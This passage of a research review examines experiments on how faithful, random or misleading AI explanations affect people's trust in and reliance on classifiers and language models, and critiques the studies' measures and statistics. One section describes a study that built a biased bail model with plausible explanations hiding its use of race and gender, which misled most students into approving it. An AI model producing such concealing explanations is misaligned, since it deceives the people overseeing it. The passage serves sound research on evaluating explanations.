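| 97% classifier, right advice | 32 of 105 | 22 of 104 | 31 of 98 |
| 76% classifier, right advice | 22 of 70 | 17 of 80 | 20 of 67 |

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 4 of 11 against 1 of 17, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The 76% classifier provides a better test because it made three or four mistakes in each set. Participants accepted its wrong advice 12% of the time with faithful words, 11% with random words and 9% with none. If faithful explanations make people follow errors, the effect should have appeared here too.

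The last two rows show a more consistent difference. When the classifier was right and the participant had been wrong, people who saw random words highlighted accepted the correction in 39 of 184 cases (21%). Everyone else accepted it in 105 of 340 (31%), and people who saw faithful words accepted it no more often than people who saw none. Several of these answers come from the same person, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. The published paper gives slightly different rates for right advice, but the rate is lowest for random words there too. On this reading, random highlights made people doubt good advice, while faithful ones had little effect.

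This still doesn't show that participants noticed the explanations were unfaithful. Highlighting random words misrepresents how the classifier works, but it also looks silly. If a system marks a tweet as offensive and highlights "the", "on", "my" and "Tuesday", a reader can object without knowing how the classifier works. The experiment measured how faithful its highlights were but not how sensible they looked. Papenmeier recognised this limit and left open how users would react to an untrue explanation that looked meaningful.

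### Sensible and senseless reasons without a model

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, instead measured how sensible their explanations looked. They could not measure faithfulness because there was no model behind the explanations. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs, with labels from a simulated system that was right 95% or 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation, another saw red boxes over features such as eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw boxes over the background or an indistinct patch of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and revised them until people in a preliminary test agreed about which ones would help to identify the animal.

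Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would be right about 50 new photographs, and then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the senseless boxes expected significantly fewer correct answers than either other group. They also gave lower accuracy estimates, but the difference was significant only when compared with students who had seen no boxes. Sensible boxes did not raise either measure above the level for students who had seen no boxes.

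The students could see whether each photograph showed a cat, and the system was equally accurate whichever boxes they saw. The appearance of the reasons alone therefore lowered their opinion of the system. Random words could have had the same effect on users of the 76% classifier, even if none of them realised the words were unfaithful.

Nourani and colleagues point out that a senseless explanation might be true, since a real classifier could identify cats by the grass behind them. They treat the students' low estimates as errors, which is fair for the photographs the students had already seen but less clearly fair for new ones. A system that recognises cats by the grass will fail on a photograph of a cat on a sofa, so a student who believed the boxes had some reason to expect more mistakes. Likewise, a clerk who distrusts a loan model because it uses strange reasons may be making a sensible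 guess about its accuracy on the next applicant.

### Reasons taken from another model

A deliberately bad explanation seems much less silly when it is a normal explanation taken from a different model. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) used this method in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, with 167 online workers who had to predict the final grades of Portuguese school pupils from facts such as absences and their parents' jobs.

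The researchers trained two neural networks for the task, with typical errors of 2.9 and 4.1 grade points. They ran LIME on both to show which facts had raised or lowered each predicted grade. Some participants saw the explanation of their network's prediction, others saw the explanation of the other network's prediction, and the rest saw none. After 30 practice cases with feedback, each participant made 30 predictions and revised each one after seeing the network's. The researchers measured how far each participant's prediction moved, which they called the response shift, and how wrong the final prediction was.

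With the better network, participants who saw the matching explanation made smaller final errors than those who saw the wrong one or none. They changed their answers less than participants with no explanation, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the matching and wrong explanations. With the worse network, participants who saw the wrong explanation changed their answers less than everyone else and made larger final errors than those who saw the matching one. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by stating that seeing an explanation made participants change their answers more.

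People's final errors were lower with an explanation of the right model than with a genuine-looking explanation of the wrong one, but the statistical test is weak evidence that the explanation made the difference. The researchers averaged the predictions for each pupil within each group, then compared the groups pupil by pupil. Each group contained different people, so a group that happened to have better guessers would do better on most pupils, and this would look like an effect of the explanation. If people were divided evenly, there were only about 28 for each combination of network and explanation.

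Participants may also have been able to reject some bad explanations without knowing anything about what the network had used. Each explanation showed which facts pushed the predicted grade up and which pushed it down. If the two networks disagreed about a pupil, a participant could see a low predicted grade beside an explanation full of reasons for a high one, and reject the explanation because of that conflict.

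We also don't know how unfaithful the wrong explanations were. The two networks were trained on data about the same pupils and might have relied on much the same facts. Shafti and colleagues swapped the explanations because they thought LIME offers no measure of an explanation's quality. They could still have calculated how well each explanation reproduced the outputs of the network it was supposed to describe.

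In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used similar school data but edited their explanations by hand. They ranked ten facts about pupils by overall importance to a model that predicted grades, then edited LIME and SHAP charts to match this ranking in a "high-fidelity" version and depart from it in a "low-fidelity" version. Thirty participants saw both versions, as well as cases with no explanation. Their stated trust did not differ significantly between any of these conditions. They made more appropriate decisions with either version than with no explanation, and did equally well with the two versions.

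This could mean that people miss false explanations that look reasonable, but the study is a weak test of that. Each participant made only two decisions for each version of each chart, so each score could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The instructions also told participants to use the true ranking of the facts, so they might have made good decisions while ignoring a bad chart. Wang and colleagues call the share of appropriate decisions "behaviour-based trust", although someone who correctly ignores an explanation would score highly.

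The ranking is a doubtful standard because it shows which factors most affect the model's predictions across all pupils, and a different factor may decide the result for one pupil. In the loan formula, savings might explain most of the differences between applicants, but the first applicant has only one unit of savings, and the model refused her because of her missed payments. A researcher who edited her notice to match the overall ranking would make it less faithful to the model's decision.

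### Sensible reasons that hide the real ones

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied explanations that look reasonable but misrepresent the model, a kind Papenmeier had left for later work. They used bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

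The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted it to use. They showed each of 41 students either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
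|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Absent | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| An explanation | Absent | Included | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani describe all three explanations as having high fidelity because they agreed with the model on 97 to 99% of decisions. But a simple rule can match a model's decisions while using different factors. Two of the explanations were unfaithful in this sense because they left out the model's use of race and gender, which the students most needed to know about. The students' written comments show that they decided whether to trust the model mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

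Each group had only about ten students, and 9.1% is one student in eleven. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be due to chance. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't protect them.

The students correctly judged that a model with the rules on their screen would be acceptable, and they could not have found out that the rules were wrong, so the result does not show that they were careless. In the terms of the next section, such readers have no sensitivity to whether an explanation is faithful, and only their response bias, or general readiness to accept, can vary.

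Six other students used an interactive version that let them ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that students who could ask for different explanations were harder to mislead.

### What people notice and what they miss

The results of Papenmeier's experiment and the bail study seem to conflict on whether people trust faithful explanations more. With the 76% classifier, users trusted the system more when the highlights were faithful, but the law students trusted the model far more when the explanation was unfaithful. However, the faithful highlights in the tweets were sensible, while the faithful explanation of the bail model gave an objectionable reason. Both results make sense if people judge whether a reason is good without considering whether the model used it,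 so that they notice reasons that clash with common sense but miss false ones that seem sensible.

Two experiments each support half of this pattern. In the experiment with cats and dogs, misplaced boxes lowered the students' estimates even though no model was involved. In the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, participants relied more on a system that was only guessing when they saw reasons invented to justify its answers.

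Bad explanations don't always reduce compliance or trust. At the copying machine, an empty reason worked for small requests, though it should have sounded odd to anyone who thought about it. Random words lowered stated trust in the 97% accurate classifier no more than faithful words did. They also made no difference to trust in the 3% classifier, which users presumably distrusted because it was almost always wrong. A silly reason seems to count against a system only when people are paying attention to the reasons and have some doubt about the answer. The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, which may have given users just enough cause to look at its reasons.

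For the 97% classifier, another possible explanation is that the faithful words looked nearly as strange as the random ones. Nobody asked participants how sensible the words seemed, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

People also need some knowledge of a subject to notice that an explanation makes no sense. Everybody knows what a cat looks like, and law students have firm views about race in bail decisions. But someone who reads why a model rejected a chemical compound or flagged an insurance claim may not know what reasons to expect, so a random one may not seem wrong. This could be why some of the studies that Sadeghi and colleagues summarise found higher trust with seemingly random explanations. A bank that tested its notices on experienced clerks could therefore overestimate how many senseless reasons a new clerk would catch.

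The results of Shafti and colleagues fit the pattern least well. The wrong explanations came from a real network and should have looked sensible, but people did worse with them. Either the participants spotted the conflict with the predicted grade, or the groups differed in ability, or 60 cases gave people enough experience to learn which explanations were useful. The last possibility would be the most interesting, because it would mean users can learn something about faithfulness from repeated use. Wang and colleagues found no such difference, but they gave participants only a few cases.

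These two studies come closest to the comparison that would settle the question, between explanations that are equally sensible and differ only in how faithful they are to the model. For the loan model, a researcher could use "missed payments" and "job change". The researcher would first check that clerks find both equally good grounds for refusal, and rerun the model to establish which one is true for each applicant. The clerks would then need to see enough files to have a chance of working out for themselves which explanations are true.

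## Measuring what users judged

Once the notices and files are ready, the researcher has to decide what to record about a clerk who reads them, and this choice affects what the study can show.

| What the researcher records | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings of trust or satisfaction | How she feels about the model | Whether she acts on the feeling, and whether the model deserves it |
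| Whether her final decision matches the model's | How often they end up agreeing | Whether she would have decided the same way alone |
| Whether she gives up her own decision for the model's | Whether the model influenced her | Whether she was wise to switch |
| Whether she can predict the model's decision on another file | What she has learned about the model | Whether she would use that knowledge at work |
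| Whether she can say which decisions are right | How well she separates good decisions from bad ones | Whether the explanation helped, or she simply knows lending |

### Stated trust and observed reliance

Researchers have used the word "trust" for several rows of this table. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, think this may be one reason findings on explanations and trust conflict. In one of their two examples, Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a model that spots fake hotel reviews, called the result trust, and found that explanations raised it. In the other, Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm and found that explanations made no difference to trust. The two results are compatible because people can follow a system more often without changing their opinion of it.

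*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two most common measures of behaviour. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed her answer to the system's. If a clerk agrees with the model on 70 of 100 files before seeing its decisions, and then switches on 6 of the other 30, her agreement fraction is 76% and her switch fraction is 20%.

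The choice of measure can decide whether a study finds an effect. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each person answered, saw the model's prediction, and chose between the two. Some also saw the model's confidence, others saw an explanation charting how each fact had contributed to the prediction, and the rest saw neither. The three groups differed significantly in how often they switched to the model's prediction, but not in how often they agreed with it. People who saw the model's confidence switched most, while those who saw explanations switched about as often as those who saw neither. Only nine people saw explanations, though, so this is poor evidence that explanations have no effect.

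When the answer is a number, researchers can use *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A clerk who would lend €4,000, sees a model's suggestion of €6,000 and settles on €5,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, used a simpler measure, the distance between a person's rating and the system's. They had 218 people rate how well six applicants fitted a job, after seeing each CV and a score from the system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. In the explanations for the low scores, good grades and fluent English counted against the applicant, which the researchers hoped would reveal the error. But people who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw none. Because nobody gave a rating before seeing the score, someone who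 would have rated an applicant low anyway could seem to be following the system. However, the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so harsh judges should have ended up in both.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A count of how often people follow a system mixes up two things: how readily they accept its decisions, and how well they tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the share of right decisions that a user accepts, and F the share of wrong decisions that she accepts. Then

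d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each decision gives the user a stronger or weaker impression that it is right, and that she accepts it if the impression passes a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average impression from right decisions and the average from wrong ones. *Response bias*, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means she leans towards accepting.

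| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| User B | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

User A accepts more decisions, both right and wrong, and would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, but user B is better at telling which decisions are right.

A bank may do better with A than with B, depending on how often the model is right. If the model is right on 80 of 100 applications, and overruling it always reverses the decision, A makes 70 correct decisions and B makes only 60, because B rejects so much good advice. If the model is right half the time, A makes 55 and B makes 60. Zero is therefore not always the best cut-off, which depends on how often the model is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. B's problem is also easier to fix than A's. If B lowered her cut-off until she accepted 70% of wrong decisions,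 as A does, her greater sensitivity would let her accept about 85% of the right ones, and she would make 74 correct decisions with the model that is right 80% of the time. A manager can lower her cut-off by telling her that the model is usually right. Raising A's sensitivity would take information about individual cases, which explanations are supposed to provide.

The same formulas work for judgements of the explanations themselves, with H as the share of faithful explanations that a user accepts as true and F as the share of unfaithful ones. A clerk who has no way of telling them apart accepts both at the same rate, and her d′ is zero whether she is trusting or suspicious. Few of the experiments below asked for this judgement. Most recorded what people did with the system's decisions, so they can show whether an explanation was useful but not whether anyone knew it was true. (Researchers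 can also calculate d′ for language models that read explanations, as the next section describes.)

### Measures of appropriate reliance

User B could get her score without looking at the model at all. Suppose she is right on 60% of applications, however the model decides. When the model is right, she will match it 60% of the time. When it is wrong, she will match it only when she is wrong too, which is 40% of the time. Her d′ of 0.51 would then come entirely from what she knows about lending. *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes this objection to the usual measures, the percentages of right advice followed and wrong advice ignored, because they do not distinguish a person who weighed the advice from one who happened to agree with it.

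The remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the system's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that this also lets researchers compare the final decisions with what the person or the system would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on these first answers, and both use only cases where the person and the system disagreed.

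- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Take 100 applications, with a clerk who is right on 60 and a model that is right on 80.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
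|---|---|---|
| Clerk right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Clerk wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

If she ignores the model, her RAIR is 0 out of 32 and her RSR is 12 out of 12. Together they show that she ignored it, which her d′ did not. Suppose a colleague with the same first answers switches to the model's answer on 16 of the 32 and on 3 of the 12. His RAIR is 50%, his RSR is 75%, and he finishes with 73 correct decisions instead of 60.

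These measures are closely related to H and F. When a person initially disagrees with advice, RAIR is the share of right advice that she then accepts, and 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice that she then accepts. The colleague's figures of 50% and 25% give a d′ of 0.67. The counts from Papenmeier's tweet experiment in the previous section are also of this kind.

Neither ratio means much alone, since a person who always switches has a perfect RAIR and a person who never switches has a perfect RSR. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers add the two components of appropriate reliance, some divide one by the other, and Schemmer and colleagues keep them separate. Keeping them separate seems best, because the sum is the same for someone who always switches and someone who never does. It also lets researchers see when explanations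 affect the two components differently. *Explain To Decide* reports that explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' study affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR, so there was no clear sign that the explanations helped people resist bad advice.

Leaving out the cases of agreement excludes the 8 of the 100 files in which the clerk and the model make the same mistake, even though a good explanation might have alerted her to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes such cases in its table of reliance patterns, but adds that there is little research on whether the different measures are valid or agree across fields. The two ratios are also calculated from different files. RAIR uses only the files she got wrong, which are probably the hard ones, so two clerks with different knowledge in effect take different tests.

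### Predicting what the model will do

Prediction is the measure in the first table that comes closest to testing faithfulness, for the reason Mayne and colleagues gave. Their observers were language models, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people make the predictions. They tested five kinds of explanation on students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000.

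In one version, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the other version, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the case. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

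The test cases were balanced so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise a student could score well without knowing anything about the model. If a model is right 80% of the time, a student who can see the right answer could predict the model correctly 80% of the time by always assuming it will be right.

Explanations produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy in only two of the 20 comparisons Hase and Bansal made. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised it by nearly 10 points on the altered cases. With 20 comparisons on overlapping data, one significant result could easily be luck.

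The students also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would get the altered cases right. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated for both kinds of data, but it improved accuracy by less than 4 points on the reviews and by almost nothing on the income data.

Hase and Bansal rightly caution that they have not ruled out an association between ratings and accuracy. For film reviews, their confidence interval for the change in accuracy as a rating rises from 4 to 5 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 5.2. A gain of 5 points for each step would add up to a large difference between the worst and best ratings. The study therefore doesn't support using ratings as a substitute for testing people, but ratings may still carry some information.

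### When the measures disagree

Predicting a model's output is still an artificial task, since a clerk's job is to decide about loans. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this task with making a real decision, using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. One kind of explanation showed four plates the system classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

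In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. They did equally well with either explanation, but they trusted the system more when it showed similar plates, and 62% preferred to use that version. In the second, people decided about the food themselves, with the system's advice, and the preference reversed. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more, but their answers about the food didn't justify this preference or trust. Because the question had only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures also show how often people followed the advice.

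| Explanation | Stated trust (out of 5) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists | 3.68 | 81% | 52% | 0.83 | −0.46 |
| Similar plates | 3.44 | 78% | 37% | 1.10 | −0.22 |

The pattern of users A and B also appears in real data. People trusted the ingredient lists more and accepted more advice with them, but were worse at telling good advice from bad. The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages, but the difference in how people handled wrong advice was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

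They suspect that the difference between tasks comes from effort. People who have to predict what the system will do must study its explanations, so they like ones that are easy to study, while people who have a decision to make can skim. A third study, of 11 people, weakly supports this. It used the real decision but asked participants to think aloud, and 8 of the 11 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Asking people to talk about explanations may make them read more carefully.

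Explanations can also change acceptance without improving judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which looks like a change in c rather than d′. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was better than both the human and the team. Anything that increases acceptance will then increase accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, where the model was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%.

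The most recent of these experiments recorded trust, reliance and use of explanations together. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) showed 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents it had used. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third read only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

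The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true, but in early trials participants read the documents, made up their minds and ignored the model. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the model's prediction or do more research. The results therefore measure reliance on the model rather than judgments of the claim, and a person who chose more research may still have thought the model was probably right.

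| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |

Sensitivity was practically the same in all three groups. Readiness to accept differed only slightly, and Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of the explanations on reliance.

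Stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the model's advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Its correlation was 0.26 with using the explanations and −0.29 with using the documents. Participants counted as using either one if they ticked a box saying their decision was based on it. The paper gives a positive correlation between trust and following advice for all participants together but a negative one within each of the three groups, and does not explain why. Large differences in average trust between the groups could produce this pattern, but the paper reports no such differences, so one set of figures may contain an error.

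A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this study with the same participants and correlations, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. It renames the questionnaire score from "trust" to "subjective reliance", but the items are the same. Readers who compared only the labels would think the two texts reported different measures.

### Common faults in these studies

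A study that only compares two explanations may find one better even if both are worse than no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues included a group who saw the advice without explanations, and another who saw no advice. The results also depend on what the comparison group can see. In the fact-checking study, everyone could open the documents, and 83% of the people without explanations opened all of them, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the documents and judged the verdicts about as well. That would save effort, which d′ does not measure.

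F is unreliable when a study includes too few wrong decisions. If a participant would accept 40% of wrong decisions in the long run and the study shows her four, her measured rate will typically be out by about 24 percentage points. She may well accept none or all of them, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half an acceptance to the count and one case to the total, so 4 out of 4 becomes 90%. This makes z finite but does not make F more reliable. Researchers can instead include more errors than the system would normally make. Zhang and colleagues chose more cases where their model was unsure, which lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%. But participants may notice the extra errors and become more suspicious than real users would be, so their c is weak evidence about everyday use.

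Participants also need a reason to care about being right. The workers in the fact-checking study and the food experiments received a fixed fee, so careless answers did not reduce their pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 47 offered both a basic fee and a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts.

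A bonus for accuracy doesn't necessarily reward people for checking a model's advice. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct answer and took away 2 cents for each wrong one, over 40 cases. Someone who always followed the model would have earned about $1.30, while participants earned an average bonus of $1.16. When a model is more accurate than its users, they can earn a good bonus by accepting its advice without checking it. Researchers who want to know whether people can spot errors might do better to pay participants extra for each error they catch. That would push people towards rejecting advice, so every group in the study needs the same payment terms.

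The last fault is in the statistics. In the food experiment, 84 people received the system's advice and gave 24 answers each. The researchers found that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, with a p-value of 0.02, but their test treated the 2,016 answers as if each had come from a different person. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other because some people know more about food. If the correlation between them was only 0.05, the data would be worth

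2,016 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.05) ≈ 940

independent answers, and the p-value would rise to about 0.12. The comparison between ingredient lists and similar plates doesn't have this fault, because it compared each person's results under one explanation with the same person's results under the other.

Results can depend on which test cases were chosen, just as they can depend on which people took part. The 208 participants in the fact-checking study all judged the same eight claims, four of which had wrong verdicts. Another four mistakes might have been easier or harder to catch, and recruiting more people would not reduce that uncertainty. Hase and Bansal allowed for both kinds of chance by repeatedly redrawing samples of their students and of their test cases, which is partly why their confidence intervals are wide.

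## Testing readers of explanations written by language models

In most of the experiments so far, explanations were coloured words, boxes on photographs or charts of factors, and a bad one often looked bad. An explanation written by a language model usually reads well even when it is bad. A model asked to justify refusing a loan will write an orderly paragraph about debts, and it can usually write an equally orderly one for approving the same loan, as in the matched pair of loan applications described earlier.

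Training probably contributes to this. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often adjust these models to fit people's preferences between responses, and that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations. These people can't see the model's computation, so they can reward an explanation for being plausible but not for being faithful to it. This training tends to remove implausibility, the one fault that readers in the earlier experiments noticed fairly reliably.

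A page of fluent reasoning makes many more claims than four highlighted words, and readers can check some of them. An arithmetic mistake or a contradiction would be evidence against the answer. It would be weaker evidence about how the model reached the answer, because the model may have relied on the bad argument. In most studies of these explanations, researchers ask readers about the answer.

### Judging answers to questions one cannot solve

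Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether a language model had answered difficult exam questions correctly. The questions came from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The researchers wanted this because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the explanation.

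Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and said whether each was correct. They received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, so spotting a right answer paid as well as spotting a wrong one. The researchers divided them at random into five groups of 25:

- The first group saw only the question and the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
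- The third saw a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users something similar.
- The fourth saw up to 250 words by a third model, DeepSeek-V3, on why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

Sensitivity and response bias, calculated with the formulas from the previous section, are approximate because they come from each group's pooled answers.

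| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect with questions they couldn't solve. The others did somewhat better, but still not well. A d′ of 0.57 is close to that of user B in the previous section, who accepted 60% of right decisions and 40% of wrong ones.

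Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right. The table doesn't support their conclusion about traces. People who read traces accepted many more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, and almost the same share of wrong ones. They separated right from wrong about as well as readers of two-sided explanations did, though they were more inclined to accept answers overall. The two groups were also about equally accurate, at 60.5% and 60.4%.

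Two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. The summaries did too, by smaller margins, although the paper describes the two-sided explanations as the only kind that did both. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 percentage points, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4.

In the paper, "false trust" means the share of a group's accepted answers that were wrong. According to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in the results, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and the other groups ranged from 40.9% for two-sided explanations to 43.9% for one-sided ones. All these figures would be much lower with a more accurate model. If R1 had been right nine times out of ten and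 people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 7% for both traces and two-sided explanations.

### What 25 people per group can show

Each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.18, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about 0.26. The largest gap, between traces and the answer alone, is 0.41, or 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gap of 0.03 between traces and two-sided explanations is much too small to show which is better. These standard errors are probably too low, because they were calculated as if each person's eight judgements were independent. The percentages for the answer alone and the two-sided explanations also fit 24 people better than 25.

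The difference in bias is also uncertain. Readers of traces had a c about 0.2 lower than readers of two-sided explanations, with a standard error of 0.13. People accepted 75% of right answers when they read the trace and 60% when they saw only the answer. This is one of the clearer results, with a p-value of about 0.03 on a simple test, before any correction for the number of comparisons one could make in the table.

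The appendix to the paper contains significance tests that compare each group with the two-sided one.

| Comparison with two-sided explanations | Published p-value | p-value if all judgements were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone: fewer correct judgements | 0.032 | about 0.15 |
| Arguments for: more wrong answers accepted | 0.017 | about 0.12 |
| Traces: correct judgements | 0.933 | about 0.99 |

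In the published test, too, traces did as well as two-sided explanations. The two significant results are puzzling because the estimates are more certain than those from a simple calculation that ignores differences between people and between questions. The researchers' statistical model allows for those differences, which normally makes estimates less certain. For the first comparison, the published interval for the odds ratio (the odds of a correct judgement with the answer alone, divided by the odds with two-sided explanations) runs from 0.53 to 0.97. The simple calculation gives about 0.50 to 1.11, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The appendix's interval for the plain difference in accuracy, from −2.6 to +17.0 percentage points, also includes no difference. It would be safer to treat both results as unproven.

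An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 in d′ would require about 80 people per group, each answering eight questions. More varied questions would also help, because four of the eight in this study were the same for every participant. Half of all the judgements therefore depend on how convincing R1 happened to be on those four.

### Arguments for and against

Two-sided explanations are still a reasonable idea, and Palod and colleagues compare them to asking a reviewer for both the strengths and the weaknesses of a paper. Whether they help depends on what the arguments against the answer contain. In one of the paper's examples, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. V3 argued against the answer by listing mistakes someone might make with such an integral, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that R1 had made any of them. Such general warnings could accompany any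 answer, so they give readers a reason to be more careful, which should change c, but little help in deciding which answers to be careful about.

The figures fit this account, but they are too uncertain to confirm it. When the arguments against were added, readers accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, down from 58.0%, and 67.7% of right ones, down from 74.0%. Most of the change is in c, which measures readers' general reluctance to accept answers and rose from −0.42 to −0.19. The measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, d′, rose only from 0.44 to 0.54.

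More caution is useful if wrong answers are common or harmful. If a model were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, readers of traces would judge 69% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 65%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the explanation would judge 80% correctly. A hospital might still prefer two-sided explanations, because its staff would approve fewer wrong answers.

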